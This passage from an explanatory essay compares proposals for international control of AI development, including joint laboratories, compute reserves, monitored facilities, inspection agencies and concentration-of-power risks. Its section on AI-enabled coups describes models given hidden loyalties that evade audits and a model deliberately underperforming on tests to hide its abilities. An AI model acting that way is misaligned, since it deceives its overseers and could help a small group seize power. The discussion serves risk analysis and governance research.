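The designers have a partial answer. They intended the laboratory to pursue several lines of research that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on what they can do, rather than to beat American companies at their own method. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of its spending on compute and staff for basic research, and they would accept a success rate as low as 10% if the successes were large enough. A breakthrough could make up for a smaller cluster.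 But governments would be paying tens of billions of euros for the chance of one, and a company that read the published results could apply them on more chips.

Each member state would send a political representative to the governing board, which would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major releases. The director would run daily operations. Two boards of independent experts would advise, and companies could fund projects but not vote. Under the proposal, the founders would decide the exact voting weights and thresholds, so it is not yet clear whether, for example, France and Germany could block a decision together.

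Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, an existing form of EU body, to a new treaty because it would be faster to set up. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. It is a less encouraging precedent for hiring, because its 2023 recruitment round fell short of its target and left it with only 36 staff.

### A partnership of bridge powers

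Abecassis and colleagues leave more open, naming no members and setting no budget because they do not want to pre-empt the founders' decisions. They mostly examine whether a partnership could reach the frontier at all.

The partner countries start with little compute. In October 2025 the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States came to about 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Five European gigafactories are expected to add at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If they open on time, each would be slightly larger than one of the five campuses in Juijn and colleagues' design. The partnership would still depend on chips designed by American companies, and the paper acknowledges that removing this dependence would take a separate investment.

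Abecassis and colleagues are more confident about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes a researcher who left France twenty years ago and has worked in California since. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, large clusters and a public mission could bring many such people home. That is possible, but the 87 are only potential recruits for the partnership.

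Researchers disagree about whether a laboratory that came close to the frontier without reaching it would be worth the money. Juijn and colleagues doubt it, because they expect customers to choose the best models, so an underfunded project could produce something almost nobody uses. Abecassis and colleagues think even an unsuccessful attempt would leave trained staff, good datasets and more capable governments, and they argue that the partnership could influence AI policy without leading the field. But they also think only a competitive model would protect members from dependency.

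Both views are plausible because they concern different users. A software company will probably switch to whichever model is best this month. A defence ministry might accept a model six months behind if no foreign government could turn it off. The weaker the laboratory's model, the more the case for the laboratory depends on users like the defence ministry. A group of governments could serve those users with a smaller laboratory than one built to win the commercial market.

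### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's member states outlaw advanced AI development outside MAGIC. They suggest limiting training to 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The limit was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about ten times as many operations by Juijn and colleagues' figure. Cloud companies would enforce the limit by refusing larger jobs, and member states would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

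The laboratory would sit in a neutral and stable country, with Singapore suggested as the host. It would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks. They would begin by building systems that were no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If they succeeded, they would gradually make the systems more capable. Whenever they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Members would share the results equally, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on once made.

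MAGIC fits the safety arguments best, because a laboratory with no rivals can take as long as it needs. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that having only one laboratory could also slow safety research, since many groups trying different ideas would probably learn faster. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though it would be somewhat less secure. They also admit that better algorithms will let people build dangerous models with less compute, so the legal limit on compute would have to keep falling.

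The largest gap is in who decides whether a system is safe enough for the next step, a question on which experts may well disagree. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, leaves this judgement to world leaders and AI experts under "democratic oversight". Neither document has a voting rule. If American and Chinese representatives disagreed about whether a model was safe, a rule that work stops without agreement would let either side block progress, while a rule that work continues would defeat the laboratory's purpose. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal that builds on MAGIC, looks to the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s forerunner of the European Union, for a model of decision-making.

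Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to any of this. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty later.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill bases his proposal on what the United States might accept. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China could join later as an investor.

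Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Non-members that respected the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off trade in AI with countries that neither joined nor respected the limit.

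The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because the project would gain a large enough lead to slow down at the dangerous moments.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is far above Abecassis and colleagues' projections and closer to other forecasts they cite for an entire computing cluster. If he is right, the eight smaller founders would together owe at least $150 billion for their 15% share of a single run.

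### Who would decide in Intelsat for AGI

Votes would be based on ownership shares. The United States would hold 52%. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include which company builds the AI, what limits to set on the values that developers give it, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The United States could block any of these decisions, because everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes. To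 pass one, it would need nearly 15 percentage points more. The other eight founders would have 15 between them, enough to bring the total to 67%.

The core of the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while "letting the US call the shots day to day", which would make the project faster and more acceptable to Washington. At CERN, by contrast, each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides, according to Chatham House. Under that rule, any five founders could overrule the United States, which would presumably refuse to join.

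The two-thirds requirement is weaker than it first appears, because only countries can vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or about 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds. The American share also depends on whether countries in good standing would vote, which is unclear because they are not members.

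| Who votes | Shares with votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

If the American share exceeds two-thirds, the only check left in the voting rule is that six founders must agree. Any four founders could still block a major decision. The United States would need the support of five others, such as its four Five Eyes partners and one of the chip-supply countries.

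MacAskill also drafted a treaty, which lacks that check. It requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, but not the founders' agreement. It also leaves unclear whether shares held by companies, or shares not yet sold, count towards the total. If they do not, the United States would have at least 67.5% of the votes on the first day, before anyone had bought a share, and could amend the treaty alone.

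This looks like an oversight, because MacAskill's main proposal includes the founders' agreement and he expects many of the details to be wrong. The treaty could easily fix it by requiring the consent of six founders and counting every share in the total, whether or not its owner may vote. If companies then held the whole 23%, the United States would still have 52% and would need at least 14.7 points from the other countries.

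A harder problem is that the treaty's list of major decisions does not include stopping a training run. The members would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could require a pause in certain circumstances. In any situation the policy did not cover, the members would apparently decide whether to continue by an ordinary vote, which the United States would win. The other founders would then have to rely on the technical means MacAskill would give them, including switches that shut down the data centres.

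### A coalition or the United Nations

MacAskill thinks a global project led by the UN would be more legitimate than his coalition and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a conflict. He still prefers the coalition because he considers it more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and less likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments.

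The point about deadlock depends on which part of the UN would be in charge. A specialised agency could buy chips and train models without a vote in the Security Council. It would need a Council vote only to impose a limit on countries that had not agreed to one. A coalition could not bind those countries either, and could only offer them benefits or refuse to trade with them. The coalition's advantage is that its founders include the countries that design the leading chips and make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

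Feasibility is a stronger argument, though a relative one. The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from the coalition. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project. MacAskill concedes that governments today are far from considering many of these threats. He expects that to change if leaders come to believe an intelligence explosion is close, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet. The coalition is therefore easiest to form in the situation he considers less likely.

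The loss of legitimacy is large. The nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's population, and MacAskill himself calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems if the first AGI project might end up governing the world. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding a coalition of hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

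That is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but a much less persuasive reason to leave out the other seven billion people, who would gain nothing from the size of the first step. Counting by multiplication also makes each added person matter less as more people have a say, which is not how democracies usually justify the vote.

Forethought's second argument is based on a survey in 24 countries. Across all 24, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Broader membership might therefore bring in more governments and voters who would tolerate authoritarian control. The survey supports some caution about who gets a vote, but limiting membership to the likely coalition countries would not rule out authoritarian control, since 31% of respondents there approved of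 it and one country would hold 52% of the vote.

States could set different memberships for different tasks. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes both an international agency to monitor national AI rules and a separate American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar distinction within MAGIC, where many states could join the ban but only a carefully selected group would work on the most sensitive research. The wider group would have some say over the limits on AI, but the narrower one would still control the most powerful models.

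MacAskill's support for the whole idea is tentative and has weakened. In a note to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum version of his proposal, he says he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Either would reduce the value of a monopoly that can pause AI development. A country worried about losing access to foreign models would still have a reason to share the cost of building one.

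## The case for international control that limits AI development

MacAskill proposes that a coalition build AGI sooner so that it would have time to slow down near the end of development. In other proposals, an international body would control compute mainly to hold back the most dangerous AI work, whoever is doing it, and would not build AGI itself.

### Why limit AI through its chips

People who want limits doubt that developers will learn to control very capable systems before they build them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies this danger, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put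 the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. Sastry and colleagues mention less dramatic reasons for a slowdown: companies may be unable to protect their models from theft, or society may need longer to adapt.

Slowing AI development also does harm, because medicines that AI would have found arrive later. Sastry and colleagues call the downsides of slowing down extremely large. The case for limits therefore depends on how likely a disaster is and how much extra time would help prevent it.

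A country that wants to limit AI development can't do much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any lasting limit would have to cover every country able to train frontier models, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to restrict in a way that outsiders can check.

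### A reserve that buys chips and releases them slowly

Governments could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Sastry and colleagues consider this crude. Chips would become more expensive, which would hurt the users who already struggle to afford them. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and fight the cap. They would also invest less in new factories, so production could take years to recover if governments later wanted more. The cap would also have little effect on who got the chips.

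Sastry and colleagues describe an alternative, a compute reserve, in which one government or several together would buy most or all of the newest AI chips from the leading makers. They would pay the market price, so the makers would keep their income and their reason to build factories. The United States could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first.

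The reserve could rent out its chips for work that doesn't speed up frontier AI, such as graphics rendering or low-risk AI projects. This would earn back some of the purchase price. The operator would have to monitor the chips to make sure customers used them only for such work.

Every six months or so, the operator would review how well recent safety measures had worked and decide how many chips to release, by selling them or renting out time on them. It could turn away buyers it had not vetted and tell companies and governments which safety measures it wanted improved before the next review. States would have a strong incentive to join if the reserve became the main source of advanced chips.

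In an example from Sastry and colleagues, the first review finds that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly. Buyers then get half of each order they placed in the previous six months, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six more months. In this version, the reserve pays only for the chips it withholds. If companies order a million chips every six months, they would get 500,000 after this review and the reserve would buy the other 500,000.

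| Decision | Chips released at this review | Chips then held by the reserve | Total released so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review: withhold half of the new orders | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Second review, option A: release everything | 1,500,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Second review, option B: release the old chips, withhold half of the new orders | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Second review, option C: keep the old chips, withhold half of the new orders | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

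Under option A, buyers finish the year with as many chips as they would have had without a reserve, but half a million arrive six months late. If the reserve chose option B at every review, half of all chips would always arrive six months late. Only option C keeps increasing the number of chips held off the market, and it requires new money every time.

That money would run to tens of billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the million chips in option C would cost about $31 billion. Actual orders are larger. The large cloud companies are projected to spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. If half of that goes on chips, withholding half of six months' orders would cost nearly $100 billion.

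The reserve would also slow AI less than these numbers suggest, because it would not affect the chips that companies already have. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If a reserve withheld half of all new chips for a year, the stock outside the reserve would still grow 1.8-fold. Researchers would also keep improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

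Sastry and colleagues list several drawbacks themselves. The reserve could give too much power to its member states or to the officials running it. Its purchases would probably raise the price of chips, although it might be able to negotiate discounts. Governments would have to spend a great deal at the start and could lose much of it, because stored chips lose value as better ones appear. They add that societies rarely let officials set the pace of an entire technical field and that officials could misuse this power in many ways, and they leave open whether anyone should have it.

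Supporters of a reserve point to central banks and the American petroleum reserve as signs that the idea is feasible. The comparison with a central bank is imperfect. A central bank that has put too much money into the economy can raise interest rates, but a reserve that has sold its chips can't easily get them back. It could keep control by renting the chips out instead, but much of the AI industry would then be renting from it.

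### Private chips in monitored facilities

Under MIRI's draft agreement, companies would keep their chips, but governments would jointly control how the chips were used. Member states would have 120 days to find every cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a facility declared to a new international technical body. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

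Inspectors would check how owners were using the chips. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Companies could keep running existing models, but they could not train a new one with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same limit as MAGIC's. Training runs of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would not need approval.

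Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips with these limits in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be poorly suited to training a forbidden model. But they think governments could find it quite difficult to locate sites with fewer than 100 chips. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and are unsure about sites with 1,000.

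Members would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. They could also cap yearly chip production, the kind of quota that Sastry and colleagues consider crude.

The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think it is necessary. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink to a third of its size every year, from sixteen chips to fewer than one within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues expect the restriction to be enforced through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

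An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Both would have to consent to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about whether a training run was safe, it would not go ahead. The MAGIC proposal left open how to resolve such a disagreement.

The same rule could weaken the agreement over time. The head of the technical body could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Suppose better algorithms made 10<sup>24</sup> operations enough to train a dangerous model, and one of the two governments was quietly benefiting from those algorithms. That government could restore the old limit after thirty days by withholding its approval.

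Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would deprive the world of some useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on investors and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That reply is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close and those few people could control it. Someone who doubts either condition would think the agreement increases government power to guard against an uncertain danger.

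Some supporters of an international agreement to limit AI development accept that governments do not yet have the political will for one, and that it might have to last for decades. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions gradually.

A plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which proposed the European laboratory, could be one of those early steps. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes that the G7 countries back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to all states. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location and capacity, who used it and for what. The consortium would publish yearly figures, study the effects of how compute is distributed, and write standards for its use. It would not own chips or move them into shared facilities. CFG sees the consortium's records as groundwork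 for a possible later organisation that could deny compute to malicious or careless users.

### Inspection and red lines without ownership

Many supporters of limits would model an agency on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities it does not own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an agency that would oversee both the training and the running of AI. Chips would report how much computation they had done to their owners and directly to the agency. Member states would agree on limits with the agency and write them into national law. They would also restrict non-members' access to advanced hardware.

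Belfield proposes a milder role for an International AI Agency, which would set safety standards, check that states and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Its inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn nothing about the content of legitimate work. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without certified regulations from importing the most advanced chips.

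This agency would allow frontier AI that met its standards, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop frontier development for years. Inspectors could work much the same way under either plan, so the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be.

Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. The first is that governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. He replies that the leading states already regard frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will show how serious it is. The second is that AI is only software, and he replies that training it takes enormous data centres. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, which he disputes. The point about data centres is the most persuasive, but it applies better to training than to use. Once a developer has released a model's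 weights, an inspector at the original data centre can't control the copies. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals would be much weaker if researchers found ways to train frontier models with much less compute or across scattered sites.

The LessWrong essay that calls a CERN for AI a distraction reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. It argues that the main obstacle to safe AI is weak enforcement and political will, not insufficient research. It therefore proposes that governments agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then create an agency to verify compliance. It also predicts that merging the leading companies into one project would be much harder than founding a new agency. But weak political will is a problem for the agency too, because inspectors achieve little by reporting a breach to governments that do not want to act.

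### What ownership would add to inspection

Public ownership of the chips would help most when a forbidden training run has to be stopped. An inspector who finds one has to persuade a government to stop it, while the owner of the chips can refuse the job or turn off the machines. The public body could also act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court, and it could give the withheld chips to safety researchers.

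Governments can already stop some AI work without owning chips. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An international inspectorate would have this power only if states granted it. Scher and colleagues propose granting it by fitting chips with mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable them remotely. Secure versions might take two to five years to develop, and owners would then need time to refit or replace their chips. Until then, a body that owned its chips could stop them more reliably than a body that only inspected other people's, as long as the host state cooperated.

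Ownership costs far more than inspection, and it could affect the owner's judgement. A reserve that had borrowed $100 billion would need income from its chips, so it would be under pressure to classify more work as low-risk or to release chips early. An inspectorate funded by members' dues would have less reason to do either. A reserve would also need inspectors anyway, because companies would still own most of the world's existing chips. For most of the aims in these proposals, inspection with a legal power to halt work looks like better value. Ownership makes more sense as a way to control new chips if governments agree that AI must slow down but can't agree on rules for every data centre.

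### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No company could risk slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. A compute reserve could be one of these tools, but the letter's request does not mention one or any other international holder of compute.

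Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

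Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

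Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. He also supports three American bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). None of these measures involves an international body holding computing power.

The waiting period might delay AI progress much less than Amodei hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous, only slightly worse model. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland (2026), of the same group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the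 automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results depend on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is limited reassurance, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. His preferred domestic measure is a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. He names MIRI's draft as one possible international deal. Of these 2026 proposals, that draft comes closest to international control of compute, though companies would still own their chips.

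## The case against placing so much capability in one body

A joint laboratory with a legal monopoly, or a reserve that bought most new chips, would put much of the world's AI capability under one authority. Some researchers who share the aims of these proposals oppose them for that reason. Their argument applies even if the authority is honest and well run.

### Why a good mandate may not be enough

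The founders of a pool holding most of the world's compute could appoint an honest first director, but they couldn't choose every later one. If each later director had a 2% chance of being willing to abuse the post, the chance of at least one abuser among twenty would be about 33%. In most organisations an abusive director would be a serious but temporary problem, because other people could expose the director, refuse orders or take their business elsewhere. A director who controlled far better AI than anyone else might use it to prevent all of this and stay in office.

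Honest mistakes would also be harder to correct. If one of five developers uses a flawed safety method, the other four may notice that its systems behave oddly. With only one developer, everyone relies on the flawed method and nobody outside has a comparable system to test it against.

Sastry and colleagues see real uses for public control of compute but share some of this worry. They warn that centralised power has often suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions, and that a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a global AI project could become powerful compared with any single state that signed up to it.

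None of this shows that a disaster would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the reasonable standard that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. Researchers at Forethought have tried to explain both.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if the United States government merged the Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. They compare the effects on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

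Hadshar and Davidson think removing Western competitors might improve safety only a little, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can even improve safety, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

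The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Merging American compute could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic. If the government had justified the merger as the way to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a large lead.

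The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and probably sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

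They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Customers would probably get worse service, because a company with rivals has to sell its best models quickly and cheaply, while a monopoly can keep them for itself. The project would also grow closer to the government, because a president has limited time and would give more of it to one project than to each of several.

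The designers of a single project could reduce these effects by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project would follow these rules only as a matter of policy, whereas a company with rivals shares its models to avoid losing business. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

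Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear and think the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The guess also depends on how they rank the dangers, since they put the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would value extra time for safety work much more, and might accept a good deal of concentration to get it.

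### What carries over to an international body

Hadshar and Davidson assume a project tied to the US government. Parts of their analysis apply differently to an international body, depending on its size and membership.

| Consideration | One Western project | International laboratory with a global monopoly | Shared pool with a few per cent of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | May get worse | Largely ends if China joins and complies | Little effect |
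| Competitors that can expose or resist it | China | None | All the present companies, and China |
| Ties to one government | Very close | Looser, unless one state dominates the votes or hosts the machines | Looser, with the same exception |
| Pressure to offer good services | No Western competition | No competition, though members can demand access | Users who can pay can go elsewhere |
| Theft of weights | Fewer systems, larger target | The same, with staff from many countries | Little to steal unless users train valuable models |

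Chinese membership would remove the fear that centralising might provoke China, but it would also remove the last competitor. China could resist a purely Western project, and people who distrusted that project could at least compare its systems with Chinese ones. MacAskill's coalition, led by the United States and founded without China, is closer to the Western project, so most of Hadshar and Davidson's concerns apply to it, though eight allied governments would provide an additional check.

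A public compute reserve that bought nearly all the newest chips could gain a monopoly on frontier AI training without any law granting it one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an American government project could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere by taking up the necessary computing resources.

International staffing would make security harder. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an organisation could prevent espionage if its researchers and managers came from nearly 200 countries and some perhaps had diplomatic protection. However, a government that already has lawful access to a model has less reason to steal it.

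### How AI could make coups easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. All of them can refuse, and anyone a plotter approaches for help may report the plot. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could fight, administer and work as well as people, a plotter would need nobody's consent. Strikes would achieve little, because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that a small group could use AI surveillance to control a whole population without millions of willing officials.

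The argument concerns AI much more capable than today's, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways such AI could help a small group seize power.

Developers could openly build AI systems to obey one person, the leader of an institution. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't specify which comes first. Some robots might then carry out an illegal order. A better rule would be hard to write, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A coup might not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could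 not intervene.

**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company who had replaced its researchers with obedient AI could order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems without any engineer knowing. Those systems could pass the loyalty to their successors, and an army could eventually buy one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside testers had little success detecting hidden loyalties that researchers had deliberately built into models.

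A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has. Developers are likely to withhold the abilities most useful for a coup, such as advanced hacking, because releasing them is dangerous. Once AI does the research, human researchers will no longer need access either, so only a few executives or officials might have it. They could use it to plan strategy, find weaknesses in the constitution or take over other people's military systems. A model with a hidden loyalty could also deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

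Davidson and colleagues think the risk is serious even with several similarly capable companies, but significantly higher with a single project. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### The director, the staff and the strongest member

In one of their scenarios, the head of an American project replaces his researchers with AI, secretly makes the systems he supplies to the armed forces loyal to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. The director of an international laboratory would start from a weaker position because he would have no army or territory and the host state could arrest him. AI that openly obeyed him would give him control of the laboratory, but not of a country.

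Models with hidden loyalties to the laboratory's head could give him influence over more governments than the head of a national project would have. If thirty member states ran their ministries and armed forces on the laboratory's models, one hidden loyalty could affect all thirty. Buying from several suppliers would reduce members' exposure, but they couldn't do this for frontier models if the laboratory had a monopoly.

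The staff would be both a risk and a safeguard. An engineer on loan from a member government might try to make the laboratory's AI secretly loyal to that government. Colleagues from twenty other countries would have good reason to look for this, and a conspiracy among people of so many nationalities would be hard to keep secret. Replacing most of the researchers with AI could look like an ordinary saving, but it would remove this protection, because the researchers are the people most likely to warn members.

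The strongest member is probably the greatest danger, because it has the army and police that the director lacks. Under MacAskill's plan, half the data centres would be in the United States. An American leader who seized them after the project had built AGI would have exclusive access to it and a large military. Forethought's plan would guard against this with the shutdown switches and by splitting the encrypted model weights between the founders, but both safeguards would have to work before the United States could disable or bypass them. A strong member could also gain an advantage by demanding early access on national security grounds.

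The coup argument is much weaker against a pool that only hands out machine time. The pool's director could favour some users or threaten to cut others off, but would not possess superhuman AI unless someone built it there. The argument is stronger against a compute reserve, which might be holding a million chips off the market after a year. If each matched an H100, the reserve would have more than half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Someone who controlled it would still need algorithms and skilled researchers, but would already have the scarce machines for a secret training run.

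### A world without rivals or exit

The economist Bryan Caplan examined in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether a totalitarian government could one day rule the whole world and last. In a preview on the economics website Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly brief. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

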